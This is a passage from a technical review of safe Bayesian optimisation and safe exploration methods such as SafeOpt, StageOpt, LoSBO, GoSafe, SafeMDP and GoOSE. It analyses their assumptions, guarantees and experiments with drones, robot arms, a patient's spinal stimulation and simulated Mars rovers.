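Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, described the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. They regarded the Lipschitz constant as one more number that an engineer would have to tune, so they removed it. Their safe set uses only the Gaussian process's own lower bounds:

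$$S_n = \{\, x \in D \mid \mu_{n-1}(x) - \beta\sigma_{n-1}(x) \ge h \,\}.$$

In the earlier example with a single test at $x = 0$, a threshold of 0 and $\beta = 2$, this rule certifies the settings 0 and 0.5 but not 1 or 3. To find the expanders, the program recalculates the predictions as if a perfect measurement at a setting had returned that setting's upper bound. A result of 2.70 at 0.5 would raise the lower bound at 1 from −0.39 to about 2.07, so 0.5 is an expander.

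The researchers tuned two gains in the controller of a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. One gain determines how strongly the drone tilts to correct an error in position, and the other how strongly it reacts to its own speed. In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and its score fell with position errors, movement and control effort. The researchers had no model of the drone's on-board software, which is proprietary.

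The program could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included some, such as positive gains, that would certainly crash the drone. The starting gains, both −0.4, were stable but performed poorly, and lowering them further made the drone unstable. An ordinary Bayesian search would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where the model's uncertainty was largest, and lost control of the drone.

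The safe search ran 30 flights, and none scored below the threshold. The first few tested gains very close to the starting point, until the model could certify a small region. The program then took larger steps to expand that region before returning to the best part for finer adjustments. The final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its new position.

Safety here means achieving a minimum score. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that an unstable drone scores much worse over a long enough flight, so a limit on the score is likely to exclude unstable gains. They also explain that the threshold cannot equal the starting controller's score, because the program could not then certify any neighbouring gains. However, their printed formula mistakenly sets the threshold slightly above that score, which would make the starting controller itself unsafe.

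The experiment used $\beta = 2$ rather than the much larger theoretical value. Under the model, gains whose lower bound lies exactly at the threshold then have a 2.3% chance of scoring below it. If all 30 flights had used such gains and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe flight would have been about 50%. Most flights had a larger margin, and the researchers chose a short length scale of 0.05, which keeps the model's uncertainty about untested gains high. The paper describes one search, so it shows that the method can work on hardware but gives little evidence about how often it fails.

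Stenger and colleagues credit this study with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation to robotics. They list later applications to rotating drives, pendulums, legged robots and car steering.

### Several safety constraints

A single score is often a poor measure of safety. A drone can follow its path precisely and still tilt dangerously far, and a slow flight may be harmless although it scores badly. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention an extension to separate constraints, for example on the control inputs or the drone's state. It models each safety measurement $g_i$ with its own Gaussian process and threshold $h_i$, and certifies a setting only if every lower bound is high enough:

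$$S_n = \bigcap_i \{\, x \in D \mid l_n^i(x) \ge h_i \,\}.$$

*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) uses the same rule with the signs reversed, so the upper bound of every cost must stay below a limit. Suppose the lower bounds for a pair of gains guarantee that the drone's tilt will stay at least 4 degrees below the maximum permitted, but the drone might exceed its speed limit by 0.1 metres a second. The program does not test these gains, however well they might perform.

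The researchers' Python package, SafeOpt, implements this version. The first Gaussian process models performance, and its threshold is optional, so an engineer can allow poor performance where it does no harm. By default, the package uses no Lipschitz constant and sets $\beta$ to 2.

Each constraint adds a chance of error. If the lower bounds for three constraints lie exactly at their thresholds and each has a 2.3% chance of being too high, the chance that the setting breaks at least one constraint can reach 6.8%. To keep the total at 2.3%, the engineer would need to widen the intervals from 2 to about 2.4 standard deviations.

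### StageOpt: expansion first, optimisation second

SafeOpt chooses the setting with the widest interval, so its choice can depend on the units used when performance and safety are measured in different ones. Suppose a robot's gripping force is uncertain by 30 newtons and its motor temperature by 2 degrees. Comparing these widths directly favours the test that reduces uncertainty about force. If the engineer records force in kilonewtons, its width becomes 0.03 and the choice switches to temperature. The SafeOpt package therefore rescales the uncertainties.

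StageOpt, from Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoids the comparison between performance and safety by dividing the search into two stages:

1. In the expansion stage, the program tests the expander with the widest safety interval, whatever its performance. This stage ends when the expanders' intervals are narrow enough or the tests set aside for it run out.
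2. In the optimisation stage, it applies an ordinary acquisition rule, such as the highest upper bound on performance, but only to certified settings.

If there are several safety measurements, the first stage still compares widths between them. Because the stages are separate, doctors in a clinical trial could begin by asking the patient only whether each stimulation is comfortable, and measure its benefit later. The second stage also works with any standard optimisation method, including those that learn only which of two settings a person prefers.

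One theorem guarantees that, with high probability, all tests in the first stage are safe and the stage certifies the whole set reachable at the chosen accuracy within a finite number of tests. Another guarantees that the second stage finds a nearly optimal setting within that set. The premises are similar to SafeOpt's. Because the stages are separate, the first may use many tests to certify settings that perform badly. If the best setting lies close to the seed and only a few tests are allowed, a search that alternates between expanding the safe set and optimising within it could find that setting sooner.

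In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on 30 randomly drawn combinations of performance and safety functions, with ten starting points each and 100 tests per run. With either one or three safety functions, StageOpt found settings at least as good as SafeOpt's and expanded the safe set at least as fast. The gains were small. The safety functions also varied only a tenth as much as performance, which probably favours StageOpt because it does not compare the two. The plots show rewards and the size of the safe set, but not the number of unsafe tests.

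Sui and colleagues also tried to make the method of Gelbart and colleagues safe by tightening its threshold. To keep the total risk over 100 tests at 10%, they allowed each test a 0.1% chance of violation. The search became too conservative to find the best setting. Feasibility-weighted improvement does not count the benefit of certifying neighbouring settings, so a strict threshold alone does not make it an effective safe search.

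The most demanding test involved a patient paralysed in all four limbs. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt selected stimulation patterns for an array of 32 electrodes on the spinal cord to improve the patient's grip. For each pattern, the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. None of the patterns was unsafe. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the search had covered the whole safe region, and after about 400, StageOpt's patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

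This is encouraging evidence that the approach is practical with a person, but it comes from one patient, and the paper describes no control condition. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's response does not change during the trial. After ten weeks of gripping exercises, the patient might have become stronger whichever pattern was used, so some of the improvement over the physicians' choice may be due to practice or recovery.

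## What the guarantee in safe Bayesian optimisation assumes

SafeOpt's theorem guarantees that every test is safe with high probability, but only if the engineer has correctly described the unknown function beforehand. The description includes a safe starting point and limits on the function's slope, its complexity and the measurement noise. Later methods replace some of these assumptions with information that is easier to supply, or give up part of the guarantee.

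### When the slope limit is wrong

Suppose a safety function must not fall below 0 and equals 1.0 at $x = 0$. If the engineer assumes a maximum slope of 2, SafeOpt can certify settings up to $x = 0.5$, because $1.0 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. If the true maximum slope is 4, the value at 0.5 can be as low as $1.0 - 4 \times 0.5 = -1$. Even an exact measurement at $x = 0$ would not reveal that the assumed slope is too low.

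The engineer cannot measure the slope first, because an estimate requires tests at several settings, and those tests must already be safe (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*). Assuming a much steeper slope can stop the search altogether. With a slope limit of 20 and steps of 0.1, the result at $x = 0$ certifies no other setting as safe.

### The limit on complexity

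SafeOpt also needs a number $B$ that limits the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that one can build from the kernel. The simplest functions in this space are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different settings:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The norm matters because the Gaussian process's standard deviation does not reflect how irregular the function really is. For two settings $x$ and $x'$, it limits the difference between the function's values:

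$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|_k\,\sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

With a squared-exponential kernel, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 1, the square root is about 0.485 for settings 0.5 apart. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over this distance therefore has a norm of at least $2/0.485 \approx 4.1$. If the engineer sets $B = 3$, the theorem excludes such a fall. With a length scale of 0.5, the same fall requires a norm of only about 2.3, so $B = 3$ allows it.

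An engineer may know from physics how much a pressure can change per degree, but the norm has no such direct interpretation, and its value depends on the chosen kernel. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical bound from realistic knowledge, except in trivial cases. Without one, an engineer who wants to be cautious cannot tell which values are cautious.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

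In SafeOpt's original formula for the intervals, the multiplier for the standard deviation exceeds 360 at the tenth test if the permitted failure probability is 5% and the maximum information gain is 3. With intervals this wide, SafeOpt would certify almost nothing beyond the seed set.

Most analyses now use a tighter formula by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$

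$\beta_t$ multiplies the standard deviation directly, $R$ limits the spread of the noise, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ tests can provide. The multiplier is at least $B$, however small the noise.

Fiedler and colleagues found that all the implementations they knew of used a heuristic instead, usually a constant multiplier such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the safety guarantee. To test the effect, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 data sets for each. With a multiplier of 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function for 27% of data sets on average, though the rate varied widely between functions. The formula above would have required a multiplier of more than 10.

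The paper also reports complete searches, because an interval can be wrong at a setting that the search never tests. Its variant, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the SafeOpt algorithm but uses a valid multiplier, calculated from the tests actually made rather than from the largest possible information gain. It still needs the norm bound. The table covers 10,000 runs per function on 100 functions with a true norm of 10. It also includes LoSBO, which does not need the norm.

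| Method | Value supplied | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Norm of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Norm of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Norm of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
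| LoSBO | Multiplier of 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With the norm set too low, the average failure rate was below the permitted 1%, but the rate for one function was 13%. The theorem is supposed to cover every function that meets its premises, so a low average does not help an engineer whose system resembles that function. With the correct norm, Real-β-SafeOpt ran no unsafe tests, but nearly a third of its searches made no progress.

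Even with the correct norm, the guarantee can fail if the kernel is wrong. In another experiment, the model's length scale was four times too long, which amounts to assuming that the function varies more slowly than it does. Real-β-SafeOpt then evaluated unsafe inputs too.

### LoSBO: safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues' Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO) takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After a test at $x_{t-1}$ with result $y_{t-1}$, the new safe set is

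$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{\, x \in D \mid y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h \,\},$$

where $L$ limits the slope, $E$ limits the size of the noise and $h$ is the safety threshold. Suppose the result at $x = 0$ is 1.1, the noise never exceeds 0.1 and the slope never exceeds 2. The true value at 0 is then at least 1.0, so LoSBO certifies settings up to 0.5 for a threshold of 0.

If the seed set is safe and both limits are correct, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified setting to test next, so an engineer can change the kernel or the multiplier during the search without affecting safety. In SafeOpt, the multiplier is part of the safety mechanism, so changing it can affect safety.

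LoSBO still depends on the slope limit. If the true slope is 4, it certifies the same dangerous setting at 0.5 as SafeOpt does. Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that an upper bound on the slope is not trivial to find, and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. In the table's experiments, the researchers knew each function, so they could compute a slightly cautious slope limit from it, and they set $E$ to twice the true noise limit. The absence of unsafe tests therefore confirms the theorem but does not show how well engineers can choose these limits for a real machine.

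LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a nearly optimal reachable setting, because that proof relies on the interaction between the Gaussian process and the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, although they did not encounter any.

### Noise without a fixed limit

LoSBO's limit $E$ does not exist for normally distributed noise, which can take any value. Real-β-SafeOpt can handle normal noise, but not the heavy-tailed noise that radar sensors can produce, in which extreme errors are much more common. The noise may also depend on the setting, for example if an aggressive controller makes a robot shake and its measurements become less reliable.

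*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only a noise model that can be sampled. In each round, the method draws many possible errors from this model and uses the largest absolute value as a limit on the real error. These limits determine the width of the confidence intervals. With one measured function, a permitted 10% chance of underestimating the error and 99.9% confidence in the sampling over all rounds, the method needs 71 samples in the first round and 171 in the 200th.

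The paper's safety theorem applies the 10% figure to the whole search. But the sampling step limits the chance of an underestimate to 10% per round, which does not by itself give a 10% limit over many rounds. The method still assumes that the engineer knows the RKHS norm, which the experiments set to 1.

In a simulated example with heavy-tailed noise that varied with the setting, the new method made no unsafe tests, while a search with standard intervals made some. The standard search used a noise parameter of 0.00001, although the noise at a setting of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.11. Some of its failures may therefore come from this low value rather than from the shape of the noise. The researchers also tuned two parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm over 200 tests without a violation.

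### Sampling whole functions instead of bounding them

An engineer who cannot give a norm or a slope limit may still be able to describe what typical functions look like. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, build the intervals from such a description:

1. The program generates many random functions from the engineer's model and adjusts them to fit the test results so far, allowing for noise.
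2. At each setting, it takes the lowest and highest values among these functions as the lower and upper bounds.
3. It certifies the settings whose lower bounds meet every safety threshold, and chooses the next test from among them much as SafeOpt does.

The standard theory requires 21,338 random functions for 1,000 settings, a 10% permitted chance of missing the true function and 99.9% confidence in the sampling. Most of these functions never touch the upper or lower bound, so removing them would not change either bound. The program counted only those that do, and reached the same guarantee with 674 functions after drawing 1,877 in total. The resulting bounds were also tighter over most of the range.

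The approach can handle functions with sudden jumps, which have no finite slope limit. But it assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random functions. If the engineer's model produces only functions with slopes below 2, the bounds may exclude a true function with a slope of 4, and drawing more samples will not correct this. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

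The theorem covers each round separately. With the settings above, each test may have up to a 10% chance of being unsafe, so over 20 tests the theorem gives no useful limit on the chance of at least one violation.

The researchers tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that must balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. They tuned two of the controller's four gains, choosing from 10,201 combinations. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. All 20 tests were safe, and the rod swung much less with the best controller than with the initial one. This is encouraging, but a single search of 20 tests is weak evidence about rare failures.

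Data from similar systems can also supply the model. A manufacturer that has tuned 20 drones could use their records to learn how quickly performance usually changes with each gain, and use this as the prior for the next drone. This is called meta-learning, because the program learns from earlier tasks how to model a new one. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) notes that one such method for safe optimisation has no formal safety guarantee. If the next drone has a heavier battery, its safe gains may differ from those of all the first 20.

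### Limiting the share of unsafe tests

Zhang and colleagues drop all assumptions about the shape of the safety function, and in return they allow some unsafe tests. If $q(x) \ge 0$ means that setting $x$ is safe, their method keeps the share of unsafe tests among $T$ tests at or below a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[q(x_t) < 0\big] \le \alpha.$$

The method uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals according to how reliable they have been so far. Unsafe results widen the intervals and make the search more cautious, while safe results let it take more risk. The search can return to the settings in the seed set, whatever the unknown function looks like.

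The limit on violations holds with certainty if the safety measurements are exact. With noisy measurements, it holds with a chosen probability, provided the engineer knows a bound on how likely large errors are. The method needs this bound because noise can make an unsafe setting look safe, and the program would then not count the violation.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a search of 50 tests may include five unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants to limit how many of the molecules it tests cause side effects. A limit on the share of unsafe tests may be acceptable there if the side effects are mild. It is of little use for a drone that breaks on its first crash, because it applies equally to harmless and catastrophic violations.

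### Reaching a separate safe region

Even when its assumptions hold, SafeOpt can reach only settings that it can certify as safe step by step from the seed set. Suppose a controller is safe for gains from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, but unsafe between 1 and 2. A search that starts at 0.5 never tests 2.5, even if that is the best gain.

GoSafe, introduced by Baumann and colleagues in 2021, can cross such a gap because an unsafe controller rarely causes damage immediately. A drone with bad gains usually starts to tilt too far before it crashes, which leaves time to switch to a controller that works. The search alternates between local and global exploration:

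1. In local exploration, it expands the known safe region much as SafeOpt does. It also learns from which physical states, such as positions and speeds, the controllers it already trusts can keep the system safe.
2. In global exploration, it tries a setting outside the certified region and monitors the physical state during the test.
3. If the system gets close to the edge of the states from which it can recover, a backup controller takes over, and the search rejects the new setting.
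4. If the test finishes without the backup, the new setting becomes a seed for further local exploration.

In the example, the search can try 2.5 directly, without first certifying any gain between 1 and 2.

The method needs more information during each test than SafeOpt, which only needs the final scores. For the backup controller to take over in time, the system must measure its state often enough, and the engineer must know how far the state can move between measurements. The controller must also work from the state in which it takes over. These conditions can be realistic for a robot, but not for a chemical mixture that explodes as soon as two reagents meet.

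GoSafe models safety as a function of both the controller's settings and the starting state. For a pendulum with two adjustable gains and four state variables, the model has six dimensions instead of two. GoSafeOpt, introduced by Sukhija and colleagues in 2023, uses the states that the system passes through during ordinary tests to learn where backups work. Its model of performance and safety therefore only needs to cover the controller's settings.

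Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum. Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm whose state had too many dimensions for GoSafe, and GoSafeOpt performed better than competing safe methods. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the two studies used fixed multipliers of 3 and 4 for their confidence intervals. The experiments therefore did not meet the conditions for the theoretical guarantee, though they show that the recovery mechanism can work in practice.

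### Searches with many settings

SafeOpt and LoSBO work with a finite list of settings whose length grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 100 values for each gain, as in the quadrotor experiment, six gains would give a trillion combinations. Fiedler and colleagues report that such methods become impractical with more than about three parameters.

The LoSBO variant LoS-GP-UCB avoids the list. Each test certifies a ball of settings around the tested one as safe, so the safe set is a union of balls. The program searches each ball for the setting with the highest upper bound on performance, then tests the one with the highest bound overall. This keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee but drops the separate search for settings that could expand the safe set. On functions of one variable, LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also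 ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten variables. They found the slope limits for these by evaluating each function on a fine grid, which is impossible on a real system whose dangerous settings are unknown.

Each ball also covers a smaller share of the space as the number of parameters grows. A ball of radius 0.5 centred in a unit square covers 79% of it, while one centred in a ten-dimensional unit cube covers 0.25%. A search with ten parameters may therefore need far too many tests to explore most of the safe region, even if it is easy to compute.

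### How engineers use these methods

Of the 110 hardware studies in Stenger and colleagues' September 2026 review, 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used standard Bayesian optimisation without any extension. Most practical applications of the safe methods use a constant multiplier, and many also fix the kernel's parameters in advance, often with a short length scale. Stenger and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as cautious and potentially useful, even though the theoretical guarantee often no longer applies. One study, on autonomous racing, reported safety violations caused by wrong kernel parameters.

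The guarantee also assumes that the function does not change between tests, although motors wear out and batteries lose capacity. Stenger and colleagues describe two studies that combine safe search with methods for handling such changes. One tuned a real quadcopter whose dynamics varied over time, and the other simulated a rotating drive whose damping slowly changed.

The review calls for researchers to show, in an application beyond laboratory demonstrators, how an engineer can determine the multiplier and the kernel's parameters before the search begins.

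## Certified safe sets over states

SafeOpt can test any certified setting next, because each test is a separate trial. A Mars rover has to drive to the place it wants to measure, and every place on the way must be safe too. It may also reach a safe place that it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this situation. Its method, SafeMDP, certifies a state only if the state is safe, the agent can reach it through safe states, and the agent can return from it to the states it already knows to be safe.

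### Why a safe state can be a trap

The grid below gives the heights, in metres, of six cells, each one metre wide. The rover starts in A1 and moves one cell at a time. It can drive down any of these steps, but climbing more than 0.47 metres (a slope of 25 degrees) may damage it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 (start) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

From A1 the rover can drop 0.6 metres into B1. It can't climb straight back, but it can return through B2 and A2, which takes two climbs of 0.3 metres. Dropping from B1 into C1 and standing there are also harmless, but the exits from C1 are climbs of 0.9 and 2.0 metres. A rover that checked only whether its next move was safe could drive into C1 and never leave. The rover could drive down from C2, but it can't get there from B2, because that means climbing 0.8 metres.

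Turchetta and colleagues define the conditions as operations on a set $S$ of certified states. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
R^{\text{reach}}(S) &= S \cup \{\, s \mid s = f(s',a) \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a \,\},\\
R^{\text{ret}}(U, S) &= S \cup \{\, s \in U \mid f(s,a) \in S \text{ for some action } a \,\}.
\end{aligned}$$

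$R^{\text{ret}}(U,S)$ adds the states in $U$ from which one action leads back to $S$. Repeating the operation until it adds nothing more gives $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(U,S)$, the states from which some path inside $U$ leads back, however long it is. With SafeOpt's rule for certifying neighbours, $R_\epsilon^{\text{safe}}$, one round extends $S$ to

$$R_\epsilon(S) = R_\epsilon^{\text{safe}}(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R_\epsilon^{\text{safe}}(S),\, S\big).$$

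In the grid, safety depends on the moves between cells. SafeMDP therefore adds a state for each move, so that a steep climb becomes an unsafe state between two safe ones.

### SafeMDP

SafeMDP has no reward to maximise. It aims to certify as many states as possible, and each round runs as follows:

1. The program updates its Gaussian process model of the safety measurement and applies SafeOpt's rule to find the states that meet the threshold.
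2. It keeps those that the agent can reach in one move from the previous safe set and from which it can return to that set.
3. Among the certified states, it finds the expanders, as SafeOpt does.
4. The agent drives to the expander with the widest interval, along the shortest safe path, and takes a measurement there.

The search stops when no expander's interval is wider than the chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. The return condition holds in every round, so a safe path to the next expander always exists, though it may be long.

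The theorem takes over SafeOpt's premises about slope, complexity and noise and adds two more. The agent must know $f$, and every action must have a single, certain outcome. The seed states must also be reachable from one another without leaving the seed set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent passes through is then safe. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements the certified set $\hat S$ satisfies

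$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat S \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0),$$

where the bar again means repeating the operation until nothing changes. SafeMDP thus finds everything that a careful search of accuracy $\epsilon$ could reach from the seed set $S_0$, and nothing that an exact search could not. The bound on the number of measurements is almost the same as SafeOpt's, and just as impractical for planning.

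Assuming that the rover's actions have certain outcomes is less restrictive than it may seem, because the transition model treats Mars as flat. Every neighbouring cell is one move away, and the unknown terrain enters only through the safety measurement. But the assumption rules out wheels that slip.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety limit was 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders stayed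 safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The comparison clearly shows what each condition contributes, but it covers only one map. The researchers also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. They fixed $\beta$ at 2, well below the theorem's value, so the intervals were meant to ensure safety in each round rather than over the whole search.

### Certifying only the states that matter for the goal

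*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which measures safety only where the result affects the task. For example, a rover that only needs to cross a plain does not have to survey the edge of every crater around it. GoOSE works as an add-on to an ordinary planner or optimiser that does not account for safety.

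GoOSE keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic set of states. The pessimistic set contains the certified states, which are safe, reachable and returnable even if the safety measurement takes its lowest plausible values. The optimistic set contains the states that could still qualify if the measurement takes its highest plausible values. The planner may suggest any state in the optimistic set, and the agent goes there if the state is also certified. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by their relevance to the suggestion, for example by the length of the shortest possible route through them. It then takes measurements at certified states that could settle whether the highest-ranked ones are safe. GoOSE repeats this until the suggestion is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the planner has to suggest another state.

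GoOSE also repeats the expansion within a round until it adds no more states. If each cell in a corridor of 20 certifies the next, GoOSE certifies the whole corridor in one round, whereas SafeMDP needs 19.

GoOSE's safety theorem is much like SafeMDP's and also assumes that transitions are known and deterministic. The theorem holds for any ranking, so a poor ranking wastes measurements but does not make the agent unsafe. In the worst case, GoOSE needs as many measurements as full exploration.

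Turchetta and colleagues compared the methods on 64 route-finding tasks at 16 locations on Mars. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find its first safe path, and its exploration cost was 13% of SafeMDP's. An earlier method by Wachi and colleagues, which cannot guarantee finding a path where one exists, needed 38% as many measurements as SafeMDP. Its exploration cost was under 1% of SafeMDP's, but each round took about 14 times as much computation as a round of GoOSE. On 800 artificial maps, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE.

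These savings are large but depend on having a goal. The comparison covers measurements, cost and computing time, but not unsafe moves. The experiments used a fixed $\beta$ of 3 and no slope limit. On the Mars maps, the researchers first fitted the kernel to 1,000 measurements at random locations, which they suggest could come from satellite images.

### When a move can go wrong

Suppose that driving south from B1 sometimes sends the rover east into C1. Its only way back from B1 now carries a risk of getting trapped. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, adapt GoOSE to such environments. They assume that the agent knows the probability of each outcome of a move but not which states are safe. For a safe set $S$ and a larger set $U$ of states that meet the safety threshold, one step of their return condition is

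$$r(S,U) = S \cup \{\, x \in U \mid \Pr(x' \in S) > 0 \text{ and } \Pr(x' \in U) = 1 \text{ for some action} \,\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The action must have some chance of making progress and no chance of leaving $U$. The program repeats this step until it adds nothing, then starts again with the result in place of $U$, because a slip may end in a state that the calculation has just excluded. In the grid, the first pass excludes C1, which has no way out. B1 survives that pass because C1 itself counted as safe. The second pass excludes B1, since its only way back might end in C1.

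The agent must also be able to reach the new state safely, through an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the returnable set. If driving east from A2 could land the rover in B1, B2 would fail this test, even though the rover could return from B2.

A simulated robot reached its goal without a safety violation in all 80 runs on eight maps, although it moved as intended with probability 0.35 and otherwise ended up in one of two diagonal neighbours of its starting cell. A version of GoOSE that re-planned when its next intended state looked unsafe, but ignored the randomness, succeeded in 35% of runs and broke the safety limit in the other 65%. The first robot's true violation rate could still be as high as about 4%, given only 80 runs.

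Tracking sets of states is hard when positions vary continuously, so the continuous version drops the return condition and checks only that the robot will probably arrive somewhere safe. In 425 runs, it reached the goal in 70%, broke the limit in 7% and did neither in 23%. The adapted GoOSE reached the goal in 42% and broke the limit in 50%. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can get stuck without the return condition, and they blame the violations mainly on poorly chosen kernel parameters. Narrowing the confidence intervals whenever the search stalled raised the success rate to 88% and the violation rate to 10%.

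They also treated unknown objects as a source of randomness. A real robot arm pushed its way between crisp tubes of unknown weight, in two arrangements, without tipping any too far. In this test it was compared with an arm that headed straight for the goal, which is a weak baseline.

### Learning the dynamics instead of the danger

SafeMDP, GoOSE and the Safe Stochastic Explorer start with a model of how the agent moves but must learn which states are safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, the designer instead specifies the safe region, for example as limits on a cart's position and a pole's angle, and the agent learns how the system moves. One Gaussian process per state variable predicts that variable's change over the next step from the current state and action.

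The designer must also supply a backup policy and a control invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in charge. Before each action, the shield works as follows:

1. It predicts the result of taking the agent's action once and then following the backup policy for $N$ steps. Each prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$.
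2. It draws an ellipsoid around each prediction, containing the states $x$ with $(x-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(x-\mu_t) \le z^2$.
3. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, the agent may act. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as the backup policy can probably bring it back. It improves its policy on short runs simulated in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm.

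If each check allows a failure probability of $\epsilon_t$, the theorem gives a probability of at least $1 - \sum_t \epsilon_t$ that a whole run is safe. With $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is 90%. It holds only if the run starts in the invariant set, the Gaussian processes are well calibrated (which has probability $1-\delta$), and the predictions are approximately normally distributed.

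The stated bound also looks too optimistic. The paper takes $z$ from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 for $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$. With 11 state variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 76% of a normal distribution. The chance of crossing any single linear limit is still at most $10^{-4}$, but these chances add up over several limits and predicted steps.

The table shows some end-of-training results, averaged over five runs. DMPS is a shield that has access to the exact dynamics, and PPO-Lagrangian limits only the expected cost.

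| Task | Return: recovery shield | Return: DMPS | Return: PPO-Lagrangian | Safety probability: PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 88% |
| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Reaching a target past an obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0% |

Both shields had a measured safety probability of 100% in every task, although the recovery shield allowed violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data. On the hopping robot, the backup policy took over at every step. The robot earned the full bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward, so the test provides little evidence about the learned policy. The researchers derived that backup policy from the simulator's dynamics, which an engineer could not do for a system with unknown dynamics.

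### The safe set and the winning region

Every state in a returnable safe set has an action that keeps the agent inside the set, and the same is true of a shield's winning region. Solving the safety game gives the complete winning region before the agent's first move. The calculation starts with all the states and removes those from which the environment can force a violation. SafeMDP instead starts with a seed set, which may contain only one state, and adds states as measurements certify them.

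Requiring returnability is also stricter than requiring the rover to stay safe forever. If the rover can park, C1 belongs to the winning region, because a parked rover never breaks the rule. SafeMDP still excludes C1, because a rover stuck there could not explore further. Even with perfect knowledge of the terrain, the returnable set would be no larger than the winning region.

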